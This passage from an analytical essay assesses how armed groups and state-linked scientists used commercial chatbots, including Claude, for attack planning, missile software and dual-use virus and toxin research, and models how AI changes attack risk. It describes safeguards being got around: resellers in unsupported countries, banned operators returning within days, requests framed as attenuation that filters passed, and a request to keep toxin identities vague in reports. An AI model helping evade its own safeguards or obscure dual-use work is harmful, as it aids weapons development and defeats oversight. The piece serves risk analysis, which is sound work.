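The strongest evidence that an armed group has seriously adopted AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). They described using several commercial chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives. One former fighter valued AI for its accuracy because learning from mistakes could be fatal, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

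The groups set up dedicated AI teams and brought in foreign trainers, so they still learned to use the tools partly from people who already knew how. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that leaders allowed only trusted, trained members to use the tools, so that the leaders could monitor what happened. These leaders still worried about what their members were doing, even with a chatbot available.

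ISWAP fighters kept dying at the trenches around Nigerian military bases. A commander who had seen a motorcycle stunt in a film asked a chatbot how his men could jump across on motorcycles. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram adds that they went on to take a base. The chatbot helped with the idea, but the riders still had to learn the skill by practising. Few groups could accept losing more than twice as many men as they trained.

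All of this is testimony, and Ingram, a former US counter-terrorism official, points out that no computer records confirm it and that nothing proves the fighters became deadlier. Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place, but ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were mostly describing AI models that are now well out of date. Some said their group had considered weapons of mass killing, though HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the group's use of AI as still conventional.

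Anthropic's report describes a more technical group, a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. The cell used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

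Wells wrote before either of these cases became public. His conclusion still fits the known lone attackers but fits the Yemeni cell less well. Software engineers who will work on missiles for an armed group are hard to find, and AI did part of that work. The cell already had hardware and expertise, so AI added labour to an existing programme, as it did for the Chinese hackers in 2025.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

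The same Anthropic report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

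In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. This took about an hour. The filter did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

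The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and both researchers mostly described medical aims. One of them asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic built them to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to judge the purposes of professional scientists.

These cases show that scientists at state-linked institutions want American AI models enough to get around the rules on using them, and that the models save them time. They don't prove that anyone meant to make a weapon, and Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

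Outside experts read the cases very differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes (quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the germs involved are current threats to public health, and armies study diseases to protect their troops. The disguised accounts might reflect secrecy, or scientists who wanted the best tools and could not get them legally.

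Koblentz's reading is better supported. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence about the country before judging a programme's purpose, and chatbot conversations contain little of that. Even a scientist's sincere account of the work might not settle the question. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

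The users in these cases also differed from those in the other plots because they were working scientists, some with access to high-security laboratories. They already had the hands-on skill that beginners in trials lacked. AI sped up their paperwork, planning and analysis, but it is unknown how much this speeds up the research itself.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A case becomes public when police find a plotter's chats after an attack or arrest, a company notices a user and discloses the case, or a former member talks. Plotters who left no trace, or whose AI use investigators never checked or disclosed, are missing from the public record. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public, so the small number of known cases partly reflects how little researchers can see.

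Boko Haram shows how far public knowledge can lag behind terrorists' use of AI. When Wells described that use as slow and experimental in September 2025, the fighters Juelich interviewed had already left groups with dedicated AI teams. The public learned of those teams only in July 2026. In *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP interview carried by eNCA, Juelich said adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

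Missing cases could make AI look less useful to attackers than it is. Careless users are the easiest to catch, and their chat logs help investigators catch them, so the record probably overrepresents failed plots. AI companies also see only what happens on their own systems, so they can't detect misuse of models that run entirely on a user's computer. Islamic State supporters have discussed such models for that reason.

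The record can also make AI look more important than it is. As chatbots replace search engines, more attackers will have used one simply because everybody does. Suppose that 500 people a year plot an attack, that 40% of them use chatbots for everyday questions, and that AI makes no difference to any plot:

$$500 \times 0.4 = 200$$

Investigators could still find 200 plotters who had asked a chatbot something relevant. If the share of users rose to 80%, the count would double to 400, which would look like a surge in AI-assisted terrorism. These numbers are invented, but Wells similarly predicts that AI will turn up in more and more prosecutions whether or not it makes terrorists more capable.

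Total numbers of attacks avoid this problem, but changes in them can have many causes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that terrorist attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. In the United States, by contrast, deaths from attacks rose sharply in 2025 by Zoschak and Keneally's count. The European figures make it unlikely that AI caused a large jump in attacks there in 2025, but they could not reveal a small one.

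Like any count of plots, these cases leave out almost everyone who dropped the idea, including anyone a chatbot talked out of it, so they provide very little evidence about people's willingness to attack.

### What stopped each plot

The table lists the cases with enough public detail to judge what limited them. Even when no limit stopped an attack, something may have kept it small.

| Case | How far it got | What seems to have limited it |
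|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosion in which the man died | Unclear |
| Vienna, April 2025 | Arrest, with no imminent plot | Secrecy, and perhaps willingness |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Stabbing went ahead | Not stopped; he used a knife |
| New York, June 2025 | Man threw a device, and police arrested him | Unclear |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Bombing went ahead | Not stopped |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Shooting went ahead | Not stopped, despite a warning inside OpenAI |
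| ISWAP trench crossing | 18 died in training, eight succeeded | Hands-on skill, until the survivors had practised |
| Yemeni rocket | Field test apparently failed | Probably engineering skill |

The need for accomplices does not explain any of these outcomes, and none of the plots depended on an insider, largely because most of these people worked alone on unguarded targets and the two armed groups had plenty of members. These cases therefore cannot show whether AI helps a small cell organise a large operation or get into a protected site. Hands-on skill mattered most in the two cases where a group attempted something technically difficult. Both groups had AI advice when their men died or their rocket failed.

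Secrecy is harder to assess. In Vienna the suspect's chats became part of the evidence against him, but it is not clear that they led police to him. At Tumbler Ridge the conversations could have exposed the attacker in advance, but OpenAI did not pass on the warning. In April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service for OpenAI that will offer support from people and chatbots to users who show signs of radicalisation. This may help someone who is still undecided, but once someone has chosen a target, what matters is whether the company calls the police.

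## How much does the danger rise when one limit is removed?

The plots on record are too few to show how many more attacks would succeed if AI removed one limit and left the others in place. Researchers estimate this with simple models instead. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard one from risk assessment:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}$$

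The attempt rate is how often people try an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Doubling any one of the three doubles the expected harm if the other two stay the same.

When AI removes a limit, the success rate of attacks may fall even as the number of successful attacks rises. Imagine that ten skilled groups each attempt one attack a year and 30% succeed, which makes three successful attacks. AI then encourages 20 amateurs to try as well, and 5% of them succeed. There are now four successful attacks from 30 attempts, so the success rate has fallen from 30% to 13%. A rise in failed attacks would therefore be poor evidence that AI was doing no harm.

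### A chain of limits

A longer version of the model breaks the attempt and success rates into separate limits:

$$\text{expected successful attacks} = N \times w \times k \times h \times s$$

$N$ is the number of hostile people. A share $w$ of them are willing to attack, a share $k$ of the willing have the skill, a share $h$ of those stay hidden, and a share $s$ of those succeed. An attack that needs accomplices or an insider would add more terms.

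The following numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 hostile people in a year, 1% are willing, 5% of those have the skill, 20% of those stay hidden and 30% of those succeed:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.03$$

That is about one successful attack every 33 years. If AI removed the skill limit entirely, $k$ would rise to 1:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.6$$

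A successful attack would now happen about every 20 months, twenty times as often as before, even though AI did not change willingness, which was the scarcer quality.

In a chain of probabilities, if only a share $p$ of people get past a limit, removing it multiplies the number of attacks by $1/p$, however scarce the other qualities are. Better advice can therefore increase the danger even when hardly anyone wants to attack. The word "bottleneck" can mislead here because it suggests that only the tightest limit matters. The shortage of willing people still matters, because it keeps the total at 0.6 attacks a year. If all 1,000 were willing, there would be 60.

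Complete removal is an extreme case. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI multiplied beginners' success at a typical task by a best estimate of 1.42. If AI raised $k$ by that factor, expected attacks would rise from 0.03 to 0.043.

### Are the willing people already skilled?

In the example, $k$ is the share of willing people who have the skill, which can be very different from the share of the whole population who have it. The result depends heavily on how much willingness and skill overlap, so the next table varies $k$ and keeps every other input the same.

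| Share of willing people who already have the skill | Expected attacks now | Expected attacks with no skill limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.6 | 1.25 times |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.6 | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 1,000 times |

All three cases end at 0.6, but they differ in how much protection the lack of skill provided before. The fewer willing people already have the skill, the more AI advice raises the danger.

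Skill and willingness to attack sometimes occur in the same people. Aum Shinrikyo had a doctor and a trained virologist among its senior members, and committed people can train to gain the skills they lack. But al-Qaeda had trouble finding people for the 9/11 attacks who were both willing and suitable. The overlap also varies with the type of attack. Almost anyone willing to attack with a knife has the skill, but very few willing people could make a biological weapon.

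The calculation also assumes that people who get their skill from AI would do as well at the later steps as people who had it before. They might be more careless. Suppose that the half a person a year (on average) who was already skilled performs as before, but the other 9.5 are only half as likely to stay hidden and half as likely to succeed:

$$0.5 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 + 9.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.15 \approx 0.17$$

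Attacks then become about six times as frequent instead of twenty.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a chain of this kind to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The model compares today's risk with the risk after a hypothetical AI system has taught laboratory skills to many more people and helped them plan. The number of people able to carry out the work rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

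The risk rises less because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that Righetti judges less likely to try. In the model, the initial rate of attempts among people with doctorates in laboratory biology is ten times the rate among other science graduates. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the rate among those other graduates, so the limits are not independent. Such a link is plausible, since al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons after hearing how easy they were to make.

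These rates are judgements about a very rare event. Righetti's 90% range for today's risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, so that uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect of AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were slightly lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had seen Righetti's reasoning and worked from the same scarce evidence.

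### AI for planning and for coordination

Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely AI is to increase each of their three terms, but they do not assign numerical values to the terms themselves. They use a scale from British intelligence assessments, in which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, "a realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%, and "likely or probable" means 55% to 75%.

| Use of AI | Period | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
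|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | Moderate |
| | As AI advances | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordinating groups | Near term | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Low |
| | As AI advances | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

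All of this assumes that armed groups get access to AI systems capable enough to matter. The judgements about planning also assume that AI agents will get better at physical work.

The case is more speculative for coordination. Armed groups already make one-off deals with groups whose beliefs they do not share, but the risk of exposure and the difficulty of finding and checking partners limit such deals. Kempkey and colleagues think AI might ease some of these problems. It might also handle enough routine communication and logistics for a state to build a network of proxies much faster than Iran did. They have found no case of AI enabling cooperation between groups that was impossible before, and they expect distrust, ideology and competition to keep groups apart in the near term.

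Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian terrorist networks, which found that trust in operational leaders held the networks together more than ideology did. They take this as a sign that ideological differences are less of a barrier than people assume. But if personal trust matters most, software that handles messages and schedules doesn't do the hardest part, which is building that trust.

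These judgements leave out the size of each change, which matters a lot because the three terms multiply. Within the same row of the table, AI could raise attempts, success and severity by 10% each, increasing expected harm by a third, or double all three, increasing it eightfold.

### Skill or organisation in ransomware

Cybercrime provides more data than terrorism and raises the same argument about which limit matters most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. It breaks the chance of success into a chain of steps and estimates the chance of each step given success at the one before, so it does not treat the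 steps as independent.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts and estimate the effect for all nine models.

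The simulated experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new ransomware gangs. In some answers, they treated technical skill as the main barrier, so AI would let in groups that had money and organisation but lacked expertise. In others, they stressed that a gang also needs about $1 million, criminal contacts, a well-run team and a tolerance for risk. They agreed that weak AI would change little, but their predictions diverged as the AI they had to imagine became more capable. For the most capable system, the predictions ranged from a modest effect to a transformative one.

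One language model playing five roles is a poor substitute for five independent opinions, but the human experts had much the same argument. Some said the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was not technical, and noted that the LockBit gang had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the gang's name. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

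In the chain model, the two sides disagree about how many organised groups currently lack skill. If organisation is one more term in the chain, removing the skill limit helps only those groups, so the effect depends on their number. Neither set of experts had data on that. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes lone criminals who used AI agents in place of a team, which suggests that organisation is a weaker barrier to hacking than the sceptics thought.

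Across the nine models, no single term accounted for most of the increase in risk, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Most of the figures come from the simulated experts, which sometimes predicted that better AI would help attackers less.

### Amateurs, experts and states

The number of steps in an attack also affects who is most likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, compares amateur biologists, disgruntled scientists and governments as possible sources of a biological disaster. Sandberg and Nelson assume that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near certainty. If the steps are independent and an actor has a chance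 $p$ of passing each one, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is $p^n$, which shrinks very fast as $n$ grows when $p$ is small.

The invented example below has 100,000 amateurs with a 10% chance at each step, 1,000 experts with a 50% chance and 10 states with a 95% chance. The table shows how many would succeed if they all tried.

| Number of steps | Amateurs | Experts | States |
|---|---|---|---|
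| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 8 |
| 10 | Almost none | 1 | 6 |

Amateurs dominate when there are two steps, experts when there are five and states when there are ten. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion, that a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but weaker actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls. In the example, an AI system that took over three of the five steps would multiply the number of successful amateurs by a thousand but barely change the number of successful states.

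The example leaves out willingness, which could change the ranking, since fear of retaliation restrains states more than it restrains someone acting alone.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes much further and argues that in the most destructive kind of biological attack, one step is so much harder than the rest that only deliberate, well-resourced programmes could get past it. Help with the easier steps would then make little difference to a lone amateur. Montague concludes that governments should focus on detecting large programmes instead of controlling access for huge numbers of individuals. This reasoning is consistent with the chain model, but it depends on how hard that one step is, which Montague derives from theory because there is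 so little data. It also does not rule out smaller attacks that could still kill many people.

### Does help for experts matter more than help for beginners?

Nearly all the laboratory trials of AI have tested beginners. One objection to this is that trained people will benefit first, since they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. By the time a trial shows that AI can help a beginner complete difficult work, specialists may have been using it for years to solve the specific problems that held them back. A company that tightens its safeguards only after beginners succeed would then be acting late. The few people who have seriously attempted biological attacks also included trained scientists.

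Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, partly agree. They suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners, and that specialists in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the relevant field already have the basic competence, so they mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. There is room for such help, since virologists scored only 22.1% on questions about laboratory problems in their own areas, while the leading AI model scored 43.8% on the test. But a test score does not show that AI can carry out a whole project.

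The argument for worrying about beginners is that there are so many of them. In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who have the necessary skill, from 20% to 40%. The share among other science graduates rises from 1% to 11%, but there are about 20 million of them, compared with 150,000 biologists. If we ignore the chance that someone stops them, Righetti's rounded figures imply that the biologists' share of capable people who attempt an attack would fall from about half to about a tenth. Most of the added danger in this scenario comes from people who are neither specialists nor complete beginners.

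This is consistent with the point about early warning, because the scenario begins with AI that can already teach large numbers of graduates. Specialists may account for most of the added risk before AI reaches that level, but afterwards the much larger group of people with some training probably does.

Helping experts could still add more to the danger, because their attacks might do more harm. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. They want future tests to report results separately for each type of user. A single average hides who benefits, and modelling expected harm requires that information.

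### AI used in defence

Defenders can use AI too, and each term in the chain can fall as well as rise. In the first worked example, removing the skill limit raised expected attacks from 0.03 to 0.6. Suppose that AI also helped the police and the owners of likely targets, so that only 10% of skilled attackers stayed hidden instead of 20%, and only 15% of those succeeded instead of 30%:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 \times 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.15$$

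Attacks would still be five times as frequent as before AI. To cancel the whole increase through detection alone, defenders would have to cut the share of attackers who stay hidden from 20% to 1%.

Defenders have one mathematical advantage. Removing the skill limit can multiply attacks by at most 20, because a probability cannot go above 1, while defenders can in principle keep pushing the other factors towards zero. In practice, each further reduction tends to bring more false alarms and more surveillance of innocent people than the one before.

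AI can strengthen some limits more easily than others. It can make it harder for hackers to stay hidden by detecting intrusions, and make their attacks succeed less often by finding flaws for defenders to repair. Chan and colleagues note that the biological tools that cause concern can also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments. These would make an attack less severe no matter who the attacker was or how the attack was planned.

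No published estimate isolates the effect of AI in defence, but one survey suggests how much other protective measures could achieve. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the 46 experts' median estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI gave half of all non-experts the laboratory skill to make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also restricted access to the most capable models, strengthened their safeguards and screened orders for synthetic DNA.

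The experts thought tightening other limits could cancel most of the effect of losing the skill limit. Most of them did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. If they also underestimated how soon AI would gain other capabilities, governments have less time to put these measures in place than the experts assumed.

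Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their risk models because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. A criminal can try a new AI model on the day it comes out, whereas a hospital or power company has to approve it, test it and fit it into systems that must keep running. If defenders do catch up, risk models that count only attackers' gains will overstate the long-term danger, though they may be about right until then.
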